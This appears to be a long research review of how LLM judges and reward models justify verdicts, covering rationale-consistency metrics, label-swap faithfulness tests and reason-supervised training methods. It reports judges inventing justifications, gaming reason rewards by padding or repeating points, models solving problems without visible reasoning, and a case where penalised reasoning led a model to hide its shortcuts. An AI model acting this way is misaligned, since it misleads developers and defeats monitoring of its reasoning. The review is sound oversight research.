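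These percentages are shares of correct verdicts only. If a judge were right about 75% of pairs and 26.1% of its correct verdicts had flawed critiques, it would give a correct verdict with an acceptable critique for about 55% of all pairs. Wrong verdicts nearly always came with flawed critiques too, so about 45% of this judge's critiques would be flawed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a critique as "flawed" if it had too little in common with the human one. A critique that identified a real error the annotator had missed would therefore fail, so the figures measure how well critiques match human reasons and only indirectly whether they are true. The comparison is fairly reliable, though it was checked on only 49 critiques, which people had labelled as correct or not. Gemini agreed with 39 to 46 of the labels, depending on how it calculated similarity. Without human critiques for comparison, it agreed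 with only 36, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed with 13. This weakens the case for having models check the millions of critiques that people have no time to read.

### Planted errors

A researcher who plants an error in a response knows what is wrong with it without relying on an annotator's opinion. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers, one sound and one with a single planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. They gave the pairs to seven judges and examined the explanations given for correct verdicts. An explanation passed if it identified the relevant error or point of comparison, and failed if it only restated the verdict.

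On 245 difficult items, the share of correct verdicts with a supporting explanation ranged from 44.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 91.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%, and the intervals of all seven judges overlap, so the figures are too uncertain to rank them. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided which explanations supported the verdict. It agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 explanations. In every disagreement, the model had rejected an explanation that the annotator accepted, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. But there was only one annotator, who could see the model's decisions.

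A judge that is seldom correct can also support a high share of its correct verdicts. GPT-4o-mini supported 75.0% of its correct verdicts, but it gave a correct verdict with a supporting explanation on only 20.3% of all items. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the corresponding figures were 85.7% and 76.9%.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version, and asked three models to find it. The best of them, o4-mini, reported an error in 94.2% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 68.0%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 88.4% and 55.8%. When they reported an error, o4-mini therefore named the wrong step more than a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 more than a third.

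Models could be right by luck even in mathematics, because they had to judge a solution instead of producing an answer, and whether a solution contains an error is a yes-or-no question. The model o4-mini reported an error in 40.4% of the unaltered solutions. A judge that reports errors this often will be right about many faulty solutions without having found the fault. A correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning when many answers are possible, almost regardless of the subject.

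### Matching a judge's reasons with an expert's

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed measuring rationale consistency, the share of an expert's reasons that the judge also gives. This is a finer measure than sorting critiques into sound and flawed.

They started from the experts' notes in HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split each note into separate reasons, leaving out repetitions and general remarks that pointed to nothing in the response. They read 93 of the results and found that these kept to the original notes. They kept only examples with three to seven reasons. The judge under test lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another model compares each of the expert's reasons with each of the judge's. Each pair gets a score $s_{ij}$ of 1 if both reasons make the same point on the same evidence, 0 if the judge's reason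 misses the point or makes it only vaguely, and something in between for a partial match.

Each reason may count only once. Without this rule, a judge could write that response A ignores the user's instructions and get credit for every instruction that A broke. If that one sentence scored 0.8 against a missing product name and 0.7 against excessive length, only the 0.8 would count. A program looks for the pairing π with the highest total, divides that total by the number of reasons the expert gave, and averages over all N examples:

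$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_k}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of the expert's reasons for example $k$.

One of the examples is a request for advertisements for a game called Tips. The user wants them to promote playing in advance to relieve stress, and sets a "count limit" of 100, which the expert took to mean characters. The expert preferred response B and gave four reasons. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose B as well:

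| Expert's reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | found | missed |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement | missed | missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | found | missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | found | missed |
| Rationale consistency | 0.75 | 0 |

Anyone can check length by counting characters. The first slogan in response A has 119 with its hashtags and 95 without. Instead of counting, o3-mini credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" and noted that A had no such reference. It also praised B's emoji and its labels for each option. The remark about the heading is true but is a bad reason to credit B, because a policy could put the same heading above a text of any length.

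The best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4, with GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro among the leaders. o3-mini scored nearly 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the preferred response about equally often. Gemini 3 Flash also scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to pay for the larger model.

A score of 0.4 is low, but 1 is not a realistic target. A judge that may list only five reasons cannot score more than 0.71 on an example where the expert gave seven. A second expert would not reproduce the first one's list either. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors often disagreed even about which output was better, and agreeing on the reasons is harder. The measure also does not penalize false claims. A judge that recovers two of the expert's four reasons scores 0.5, whether its other three reasons are sensible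 or made up.

The ranking of the judges is at least stable. Two very different models did the matching and produced almost the same scores ($R^2$ = 0.983). The ranking also stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.85) on 207 pieces of creative writing with reasons from another group of annotators, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place. These checks make it unlikely that the gap between o3 and o3-mini comes from the choice of matching model or from one group of experts.

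Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training, and these results show no sign of that. A judge that relies on headings and emoji, and cites them in its critique, discloses its reasons even though they are bad. In that respect, o3-mini's critique may reflect the basis for its verdict more faithfully than many better critiques do.

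### Agreement with people does not establish faithfulness

Suppose a judge model always picks the longer response. It has also learned from its training data what expert critiques look like, so after picking a response, it writes the kind of reasons an expert would give for that choice. When the longer response is better, which is often, these reasons will match the expert's quite well. The judge will then score high on rationale consistency, even though none of its stated reasons affected its verdict.

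Some training methods encourage this. RM-R1 first learned to imitate arguments from models that already knew which response was preferred, so those arguments did not produce the preference. A judge that imitates them well has learned to justify a choice, but it may not have learned to make the choice for those reasons. The same is true of judges rewarded for matching human critiques, a method that both groups of researchers go on to try. It should make the critiques more like what people write, but it cannot by itself ensure that the verdict depends on the reasons they give.

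Human reasons are also an imperfect standard because people are not always right about why they prefer something. A judge could perfectly reproduce an annotator's note explaining a preference and still repeat the annotator's mistake about where that preference came from.

Rationale consistency is still useful. If a critique misses everything an expert noticed, something is probably wrong with the judge, whether or not the critique is faithful. A developer can also learn more from this measure than from accuracy about whether a judge notices broken instructions. But while high consistency is evidence that the judge can write good reasons, it doesn't show that the judge used them to choose the score.

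### Changing the labels and watching the explanation

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something that should be irrelevant. If the verdict changes and the explanation omits the cause, the explanation is incomplete. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that language models often rely on hidden cues in a question and leave them out of their written reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) adapted the idea to judges.

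For most of their experiments, the researchers had one language model write two versions of the same summary, with the same content but different wording. Two people compared 100 of the pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared 1,000 pairs, first without labels and then with labels presenting summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as that of a traditional summarising program. The researchers also swapped the labels, and in another round replaced them with a placebo, a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The summaries stayed the same, and their order on the page varied at random.

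The table gives the number of pairs, out of 1,000, in which each judge preferred summary 1:

| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split the pairs roughly evenly, as they should if the summaries are equally good. But in all 1,000 cases the judge picked a winner, although the prompt allowed ties, and explained in a few sentences why it was better. A person would have seen no difference in more than nine out of ten of these cases, so most of the explanations must have exaggerated a difference or invented one.

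Adding labels changed the verdicts by far more than chance would explain, from 540 to 1,000 out of 1,000, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. It is much less clear that the judges were responding to the content of the labels. If they preferred anything labelled as a language model's work, swapping the labels should have made them prefer summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. The paper's main text describes this as almost no influence from the swapped labels, while the appendix describes it as a strong influence. The safest reading is that irrelevant labels affected the verdicts in a way the experiment does not identify.

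Asking for more reasoning did not help. In another version of the test, the judges had to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Without labels, Gemma sensibly called a tie in 840 of the 1,000 pairs. With labels, it called only 215 ties and preferred summary 1 in 680 pairs. It did help to make the judge first write notes with quotations from the texts and then score the summaries from those notes alone, with no changes allowed. Under this procedure, Gemma called 937 ties without labels and 925 with them. The procedure also makes faithfulness more plausible, because the judge writes the notes before it has a verdict to defend.

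The evidence about the explanations is weaker than the evidence about the verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases in which the verdict stayed the same after they changed the labels, and measured how far the explanation had moved. They turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

$$\delta = \frac{1-\cos(x,y)}{2}$$

for the explanations $x$ and $y$ with and without labels. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. They report averages of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges rewrote their explanations substantially. But a value of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, while unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0 and so a value of about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to be further apart than two texts with nothing in common. That is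 hard to believe, especially as a separate test with padded summaries produced values of only 0.14 to 0.18 for the same kind of judge. The explanations may well have changed, but these numbers are not a reliable guide to how much.

A second measure is whether the explanation sounds more like a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Mistral scored about 0.43, Llama 0.25 to 0.35, and the other judges 0.10 or less. Under the paper's formula, explanations that leaned towards neither label would average 0.5, so none of these scores alone shows that the explanations leaned towards the favoured label.

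Even with better measurements, a change in the explanation would not show whether it gives the judge's real reason. If a judge really uses a label when there is one, its explanation should change. A judge that wrote "I chose summary 1 because a language model wrote it" would be biased but entirely faithful. Tapwal and colleagues accept part of this point, treating stability under irrelevant changes as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. The study also covers only summaries, and its judges are small models that are now old. It does establish that judges of this kind will justify a preference between two equally good texts, and that something outside the texts can determine which one they favor.

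### Changing the critique

Researchers can also keep the input fixed and alter the written reasons. Mittal and Arike describe earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or corrupted a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stays the same however they alter the reasoning, the reasoning did not produce it.

Two results on judges come close to such a test, but they suggest opposite answers. CLoud's reward head barely reacted to changes in the critique, so the score must have depended mostly on the prompt and the response. In Zhang and colleagues' streaming problem, only the verifier that recomputed the price in writing rejected the wrong solution. The two verifiers were trained separately, so the written calculation may not be the only reason their scores differed, but that verifier probably needed it to reach its score. The results may differ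 because the tasks do. A first impression is often enough to tell a good chat response from a poor one, but catching the error in the streaming problem, an overlooked "each", requires working out the price.

### Verdicts that need no written reasoning

If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, its answer must depend at least partly on those steps, so a reader can learn from them how the model reached it. Once the model can solve the problem without writing, its text may still be accurate, but the answer no longer has to depend on it. Readers can therefore infer less from a model's text as the model becomes able to do more without writing.

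The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this ability in new models before their release. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, and that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the announcement, that some of the changes came faster than the institute had expected.

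An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing. This points to better text prediction as a cause, which developers will not want to remove. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains.

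Neither group tested judges. Both were concerned with agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, and with the reasoning these models write for themselves, whereas a judge writes its critique for a reader. A model that can do without written reasoning may also still use it when it is there. But judging has never depended on writing as much as solving problems has. Scalar reward models write nothing, and one of them beat every version of DeepSeek-GRM on tasks with checkable answers.

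Critiques may therefore get better while becoming less informative about why the judge gave its score. The stronger models recovered more of the experts' reasons, as o3 did on the advertisements. Their successors will probably recover more still, but they will also be able to reach more of their verdicts without writing out any reasoning. A developer who sees critiques becoming more like an expert's could easily conclude that the judge now decides as an expert would, when the critiques have only become better accounts of how an expert would decide.

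## How can a model be trained to give sound reasons?

Training a judge only to reach correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. The clearest measurements come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), which compared several ways of training the same judge. The judge first learned by imitation to write a rubric, compare two responses on each criterion, and choose a winner. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, using either a reward for choosing the correct winner alone or their own method, STEP-GRM, which also supervises the intermediate steps.

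The results were tested on HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with notes from human experts. Process consistency measures how closely the judge's criteria match the points in those notes. Local accuracy is the share of matching criteria on which the judge favours the right response.

| Training | Correct verdicts (%) | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
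| Then outcome reward only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

With the outcome reward alone, the judge chose the right response more often, but its criteria matched the experts' less closely and its verdicts on those criteria became less accurate. The losses are only about three and four points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, but two other studies also found declines. Wang, Liu and colleagues, who introduced rationale consistency, saw it fall from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. In *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1% while the share of human reasons that the judge recovered fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The three results are not fully independent, since all rely on HelpSteer3 and two share a first author.

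Wang, Liu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason, to see what replaced the lost ones. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before reinforcement learning to 62.0% after outcome-only training. Checking a response against the request takes work and raises the chance of a correct verdict only a little, so training that doesn't reward checking does little to preserve it.

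### Judging one criterion at a time

A judge with a rubric decides which criteria matter, which response does better on each, and which response is better overall. A preference label directly supervises only the last decision. The judge can therefore pick a winner based on length or style and then mark every criterion in the winner's favour.

STEP-GRM checks the middle step with a second model, called the probe. A large teacher model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote structured evaluations of about 109,000 preference pairs, and the researchers kept those with the correct winner. They split some of these evaluations into single questions, each with a request, two responses and one criterion, and trained a 4-billion-parameter probe to answer "A", "B" or "tie". They then froze the probe so it could not change along with the judge.

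During reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own criteria. The probe receives them one by one, without the rest of the rubric, the judge's verdicts or the winner, so it cannot copy the judge's conclusion. If the two agree on $a$ of a critique's $m$ criteria, the judge receives a reward of $a/m$, which has the same weight as the reward for the correct winner. The total also includes a small reward for correct formatting.

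Suppose that the label favours response A, and that four critiques use the same four criteria. The probe prefers A on two of them, calls one a tie and prefers B on the last. If all four critiques are well formatted, GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Winner | Verdicts on the criteria | Agreement with probe | Advantage, outcome only | Advantage, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, A, tie, B | 1 | +1 | +1.26 |
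| A | A, A, A, A | 0.5 | +1 | +0.48 |
| B | A, A, tie, B | 1 | −1 | −0.29 |
| B | B, B, B, B | 0.25 | −1 | −1.45 |

The outcome reward is the same for the top two critiques. With the probe, training still favours the one-sided critique in the second row, but less than half as strongly as the balanced critique in the first row.

The probe does not check whether the criteria are worth judging, so a judge could pass it with trivial criteria on which the answer is obvious. STEP-GRM therefore adds a second component during training, in which the same model processes its own critique again alongside a good reference rubric, and the parts that the rubric makes more likely get more weight. The two components mainly affect different measures. Without the reference rubrics, local accuracy was still 63.37, but process consistency was only 28.76, hardly better than with the outcome reward alone. Without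 the probe, process consistency was 32.47 and local accuracy fell to 56.45.

The probe's training mattered more than its size. On two standard benchmarks, judges trained with the 4-billion-parameter probe averaged 79.7%, compared with 78.9% when an untrained model eight times as large replaced it. But the probe learned from another model's verdicts and will tend to repeat that model's mistakes. The comparison with human notes only partly protects against this, because Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from the same family as the probe's teacher, structured the notes and computed the scores.

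### Rewarding agreement with human reasons

Developers can also reward a judge for giving the reasons that people gave. Wang, Wang and colleagues, who found that many correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, used this reward in their method RM-NLHF. GPT-5-mini extracts the core arguments from the judge's critique and from the human one, and measures their overlap with the F1 score. The reward is

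$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda s & \text{if the verdict is correct} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ, at most 1, sets the size of the bonus. A judge with the wrong verdict gets no credit for its reasons. When the researchers removed this restriction, the overlap with human critiques stopped improving later in training, and accuracy suffered.

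Their earlier attempts show how easily a judge can exploit a reward for reasons. At first they measured only recall, the share of human points the judge recovered, so it learned to list far too many. F1 also counts how many of the judge's points match human ones, so padding lowers the score. But after longer training, the judge began to repeat identical points. Its critiques became very long, and the reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed GPT-5-mini to check for repetition.

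Wang, Liu and colleagues reward the order of the reasons as well. Their judge lists reasons from most to least important, and a model matches each with at most one of the expert's. They score the list by average precision:

$$AP = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k P_k\, I_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of reasons the expert gave, $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first, third and fourth match, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.60. If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth in the judge's list, the score would be 0.36.

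They then multiply this score by 1 for a correct verdict or 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict without a single matching reason therefore scores 0, whereas RM-NLHF would still give it 1. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and another model accepts the reasons, and 0 otherwise. These strict rules reward fewer lucky guesses, but they also penalize a judge that finds a real fault the expert missed.

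Average precision has the weakness of encouraging a judge to keep adding reasons, since a reason near the end of the list can raise the score if it matches and doesn't lower it otherwise. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited the list to five reasons when testing judges but not when training them. RIGHTDIFF removes the incentive to add reasons by counting only as many of the judge's claims as there are points in the reference. If the reference contains four points, only the first four claims count. With this limit, the judge listed an average of 3.3 differences between two responses, compared with 8.1 without it.

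Chen, Huang and colleagues also compared adding the two rewards with multiplying them. Multiplying gave 77.7% correct verdicts, compared with 75.8% for adding, and recovered 79.6% of the human reasons, compared with 71.4%. Adding still gives a judge some reward for plausible comments that support the wrong response. STEP-GRM adds its rewards, so in principle it has the same weakness. In the example, the third critique chose the wrong winner, but its advantage is only slightly negative.

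### Extending a small set of human critiques

Few preference datasets include written reasons, because experts need a long time to write good ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a judge on reasons where they existed and on labels alone elsewhere, but it did worse than a judge trained with the outcome reward on all pairs. They suspect that the two kinds of reward conflicted.

One solution is MetaRM, a scalar model that reads the prompt, both responses and the judge's critique, and predicts the reward the critique would have received if compared with a human one. It learns from pairs that have human critiques and scores the judge's critiques on pairs that do not. At each step, it trains on the judge's latest critiques before scoring. A version without these updates was about as accurate at first but got worse as the judge's critiques grew less like the ones in its training data. MetaRM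 extends the use of expensive human critiques to pairs that lack them, but it also reintroduces a scalar reward model, which now scores the judge's reasons without giving any of its own.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the supervision readable. They had 12,000 preference pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with labels only. A strong model turned the human critiques into lists of key points, and a rubric generator learned to write such lists for new pairs. A verifier then marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect points, the score is

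$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the judge had left out the incorrect point, the score would have been 6/8, or 0.75, and if it had got the point right, 8/9, or 0.89. An error lowers the score more than an omission, which should discourage bluffing. But the formula covers only the points on the list, so inventing a fault that isn't on it doesn't lower the score. Catching invented faults requires a separate check of whether each one exists.

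As in RM-NLHF, the score is a bonus for correct verdicts. The list of points also helps when every critique in a group has the wrong verdict, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. EnGRICH shows the judge which key points one of the failed critiques missed or got wrong, without revealing the preferred response, and has the judge try again. If the new critique reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the failed one.

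The rubric generator is also trained further. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, it gets a higher reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its key points than critiques with wrong ones. On the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, its reward also depends on ranking critiques with equally correct verdicts in the same order as a list of key points based on the human critique would.

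This continued learning accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. With a judge based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the full method averaged 70.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for outcome-only training. Freezing the rubric generator lowered the average to 66.7%. Supervising reasons only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques gave 67.4%, the same as outcome-only training. The human critiques raised accuracy only when the criteria drawn from them were extended to the rest of the data and adapted to it. This adaptation is risky because the rubric generator again learns from verdicts on the remaining pairs, which is what made ReVeR's rubrics less like those of experts. EnGRICH counters this by continuing to train on the human critiques at the same time.

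### Gains over outcome-only training

All of these methods beat the outcome reward in their developers' own comparisons. Each row below compares judges built from the same starting model. C2, in the last two rows, learns its rubrics from preference labels.

| Method and size | Tests averaged | Outcome only (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, 7B | seven benchmarks | 61.6 | 63.4 |
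| Average precision × correctness, 14B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| Average precision × correctness, 30B | RM-Bench, JudgeBench | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| EnGRICH, 4B | seven benchmarks | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| EnGRICH, 12B | seven benchmarks | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | RewardBench, RM-Bench | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | RewardBench, RM-Bench | 78.6 | 81.1 |
| C2 on Tulu 3, 8B | four benchmarks | 55.0 | 58.3 |
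| C2 on Qwen3, 8B | four benchmarks | 74.7 | 78.5 |

The RM-NLHF paper reports an average of 64.8%, but the seven scores beside it average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. The largest gain, 6.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter judge, comes mostly from JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1%.

Developers usually take more care over their own method than over the ones they compare it with, so a retest by someone else is stronger evidence. Li, Wang and colleagues retrained two of these competing methods. On the same 60,000 pairs, RM-NLHF did 0.3 points better than outcome-only training with the smaller model and 0.2 points worse with the larger one. Training on rationale consistency did 0.1 points worse with the smaller model and 0.8 points worse with the larger one, which is respectable given that it needs human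 reasons and so could use only 12,000 of the pairs. Still, the retest suggests that the gains depend heavily on the data and the details of training.

Part of the improvement may come from letting the judge learn from more of its data, and have little to do with the quality of the reasons. When all critiques in a group reach the correct verdict, they get the same outcome reward, so GRPO learns nothing from them. A reward for reasons still gives them different scores, so even a mediocre measure of quality would let the judge learn from these groups.

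Training with the better judges also produced better policies. On creative writing prompts, a policy trained with Wang, Liu and colleagues' judge scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the outcome-only judge. These scores came from other models, which may share the judge's preferences. IFEval avoids that problem because a program checks whether the policy followed its instructions. On IFEval, a policy that started at 84.8% fell to 83.7% after training with Li, Wang and colleagues' outcome-only judge, but rose to 87.1% after training with EnGRICH.

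### Rewarding critiques that lead to better revisions

A critique can also be judged by whether it helps improve the response. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic this way, without human critiques. The critic writes four critiques of the same response, the policy revises the response once for each critique, and a judge scores the revisions. These scores are the critic's rewards in GRPO.

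Rewarding a critique by how much the revision improves on the original is unreliable, because a capable policy may improve its text while ignoring the critique, and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice. The researchers' judge therefore reads the request, the original, the critique and the revision together. It assesses whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy followed the critique, and whether the criticized aspect improved, and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

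Each critic was tested on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, with the same policy and the same original responses. The original responses averaged 72.33.

| Feedback given to the policy | Gain after revision |
|---|---|
| None, only a second attempt | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
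| Critic rewarded for critiques that look good | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded for the whole process | +2.78 |

The control with mismatched critiques is the most informative. These critiques came from the same critic as the best ones and had the same style, yet they led to worse results than no critique. The gain must therefore come from content specific to the response being critiqued. The critic trained to write good-looking critiques also did worse than the two trained to write useful ones, which suggests that making a critique look good and making it useful are partly different skills.

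A critique that is useful for one policy may be less useful for another. When Kim and colleagues used critiques to produce training data for an 8-billion-parameter policy, a critic trained with that policy raised its score by 3.63 points, and one trained with a 3-billion-parameter policy raised it by 2.29. The reward favours critiques the policy can act on, and these may be less useful to people who hope to inspect the reasons. The critic also gives advice instead of a verdict, so the method would need some adaptation to train a judge. The reward depends on a judge model, gpt-oss-120B. Claude Opus 4.8, from another developer, picked the same best critique in 89.5% of sampled groups, so the choice of judge matters little, though both models could make the same mistakes.

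### Learning rubrics from preference labels

*C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses only ordinary preference labels. It first shows why a judge should not trust every rubric. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric and 62.4% with a random one written by the same base model. With rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly, its accuracy was 74.7%, and with poorly rated ones it was 49.3%, no better than guessing. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the other, which must account for some of the difference, but bad rubrics clearly made the judge less accurate.

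C2 finds good and bad rubrics by their effect on the judge. For a rubric $r$, it calculates how strongly the judge leans towards the labelled response $l$ over the other response $\bar{l}$:

$$m(r) = \log p(l \mid r) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid r)$$

Suppose the judge gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 gives a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 gives a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the judge still picks the preferred response. C2 samples 16 rubrics for each pair and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading.

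These examples train two models. A rubric generator learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and a judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. Once trained, the judge ignores any rubric it labels misleading and decides without one. With Qwen3-8B, C2 scored 78.5%, about the same as the 78.4% reached with rubrics from a model four times as large. With the weaker Tulu 3, C2 scored only 58.3%, compared with 70.4% using the larger model's rubrics.

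C2 is cheap because it works with any preference dataset. But because it relies only on preference labels, it cannot distinguish a sound criterion from one that merely favours the preferred response. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards thorough coverage will push the judge towards the label and count as helpful, whether or not the user wanted a thorough answer. Correcting this kind of mistake requires information that the labels lack, which human critiques can provide.

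### Better judgement or better presentation

All of these rewards depend on text, so a judge could keep its old shortcuts and merely learn to write like an expert.

Some of the evidence supports this worry. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, so a judge can learn to write the right reasons without basing its verdicts on them. Their full method raised rationale consistency by 12.1 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing with notes from other annotators. If the judge had simply become better at finding faults, it should have improved more evenly, so some of what it learned must have been specific to the subjects or habits of one group of experts.

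But presentation cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges also chose the right response more often, including on benchmarks not used in their training. Their critiques were also more useful for revising responses. When Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise solutions to programming problems using only the critiques as a guide, 87.2% of the revised solutions passed with critiques from RM-NLHF, compared with 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-only judge. How expert a critique sounds does not affect whether code passes its tests, so the RM-NLHF critiques must have contained more correct information about the code.

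Neither result shows that the final verdict depends on the critique. Learning to write about faults may make a model better at noticing them, and the model may then base its final verdict on what it noticed rather than what it wrote. One could test this by altering the critique, for example by reversing STEP-GRM's verdicts on the criteria and seeing whether the winner changes. A developer could also guarantee that the winner depends on the written verdicts by having a program compute it from them, as ReVeR does. However, the model could still reach each of those verdicts for reasons it does not state.

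*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

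The Google case is only an analogy for critics. The model there was a policy, and its reasoning was the working it used to complete a task. A critique is a finished text for a reader, and many judges reason separately before writing it. The penalty also applied to admissions about the model's own conduct, so the model could avoid it by omitting them. Most rewards for critics concern faults in someone else's text, where omitting a fault lowers the score and a reader can check a stated fault against the response.

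The analogy is closer for a judge's own habits. Suppose that a judge favours long answers and sometimes gives length as a reason in its critique. Human experts seldom do, so a reward for matching their reasons discourages the judge from mentioning length. Favouring long answers still earns the outcome reward whenever the longer answer is better, so the easiest way to increase the total reward is to keep the preference and stop mentioning it. One-sided praise made up 62.0% of the reasons after outcome-only training, but 0.05% after Wang, Liu and colleagues' training. The judge may have begun to compare the responses properly, or it may have learned not to write sentences that reveal a decision already made.

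Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding only the critique and not the judge's preliminary reasoning. They could then check whether the reasoning contains considerations that the critique omits. The separation is imperfect because the same network writes both, so habits learned in one may spread to the other. Rewarding checkable claims also helps. In the advertising example, a judge can stop praising a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters and still decide the same way, but it has to count the characters to report each slogan's length reliably.

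## Does requiring reasons prevent reward hacking?

Suppose that a policy pads its answers to look thorough. A judge that returns only a number may reward the length. A judge that has to explain its score must find something to write about the content, and may notice that there is very little of it. This is the intuition behind the claim that written reasons make a reward harder to hack. For the claim to hold, four things have to be true:

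1. Writing reasons makes the judge examine the substance of a response.
2. The judge's score depends on those reasons.
3. The policy can do good work more easily than it can produce work that merely earns good reasons.
4. Someone acts on what the reasons reveal.

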